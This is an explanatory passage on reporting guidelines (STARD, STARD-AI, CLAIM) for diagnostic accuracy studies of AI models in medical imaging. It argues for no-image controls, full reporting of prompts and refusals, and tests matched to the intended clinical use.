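Under STARD, a reporting standard for studies of diagnostic tests, authors should report whether the people reading the test had clinical information or knew the reference diagnosis, and what the people who set the reference diagnosis knew. The EQUATOR Network explains that authors only have to state what readers knew, and that this item doesn't recommend for or against blinding readers to the history. According to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*, authors should also report the planned sample size and separate planned analyses of variability from exploratory ones.

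Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) published the AI version of STARD, with 18 new or modified items, in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. More than 240 people contributed to it. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* keeps the item on clinical information. It also has items on who will use the system and whether the test cases have the mix of disease expected among the patients the system is meant for.

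*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) updates medical imaging's own checklist for AI studies. The original 2020 version already had an item for describing the AI's intended use and clinical role.

These requirements are useful, but the STARD-AI checklist has no item for a no-image control or an image swap. Authors could comply by stating that the prompt included a clinical history, without testing how the history affected the score.

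For a vision-language model, the description of available information should include the exact prompt, the answer options and any text visible in the image, and state who wrote the context and whether they knew the diagnosis. For an agent, it should list the documents the agent could open. Researchers should also report refusals, which fit naturally under the STARD-AI item on indeterminate results. In Lotfinia and colleagues' test, the text-only MedGemma declined 251 questions. Counting all its non-answers as wrong lowers its accuracy from 55.3% to 49.8%.

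### Matching the test to the intended use

The main test should give the model what it would receive in use. The other conditions then help to explain the score.

| Intended use | Main test | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting scans by urgency before anyone reads the request | Image only | Question only |
| Suggesting a diagnosis from an image and a request form | Image with the real form, including incomplete ones | The form without the image |
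| Checking a radiologist's report for mistakes | Image and report, with realistic errors in some reports | The report without the image |
| Suggesting a diagnosis from a pathologist's written findings | Description only | Descriptions by pathologists who don't know the diagnosis |

If the aim is to compare the abilities of a model with those of radiologists or pathologists, both should receive the same information. If the aim is to decide whether a hospital should replace its current practice, the radiologists or pathologists should have the information they normally have, even if the model gets less.

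How much a score matters depends on how the model will be used. GPT-5's 83% on chest X-rays might be acceptable for assigning diagnostic codes to patients' records, where a report is normally available and usually correct. But it would be a poor reason to let the model check reports, because GPT-5 scored just as well without the X-ray.
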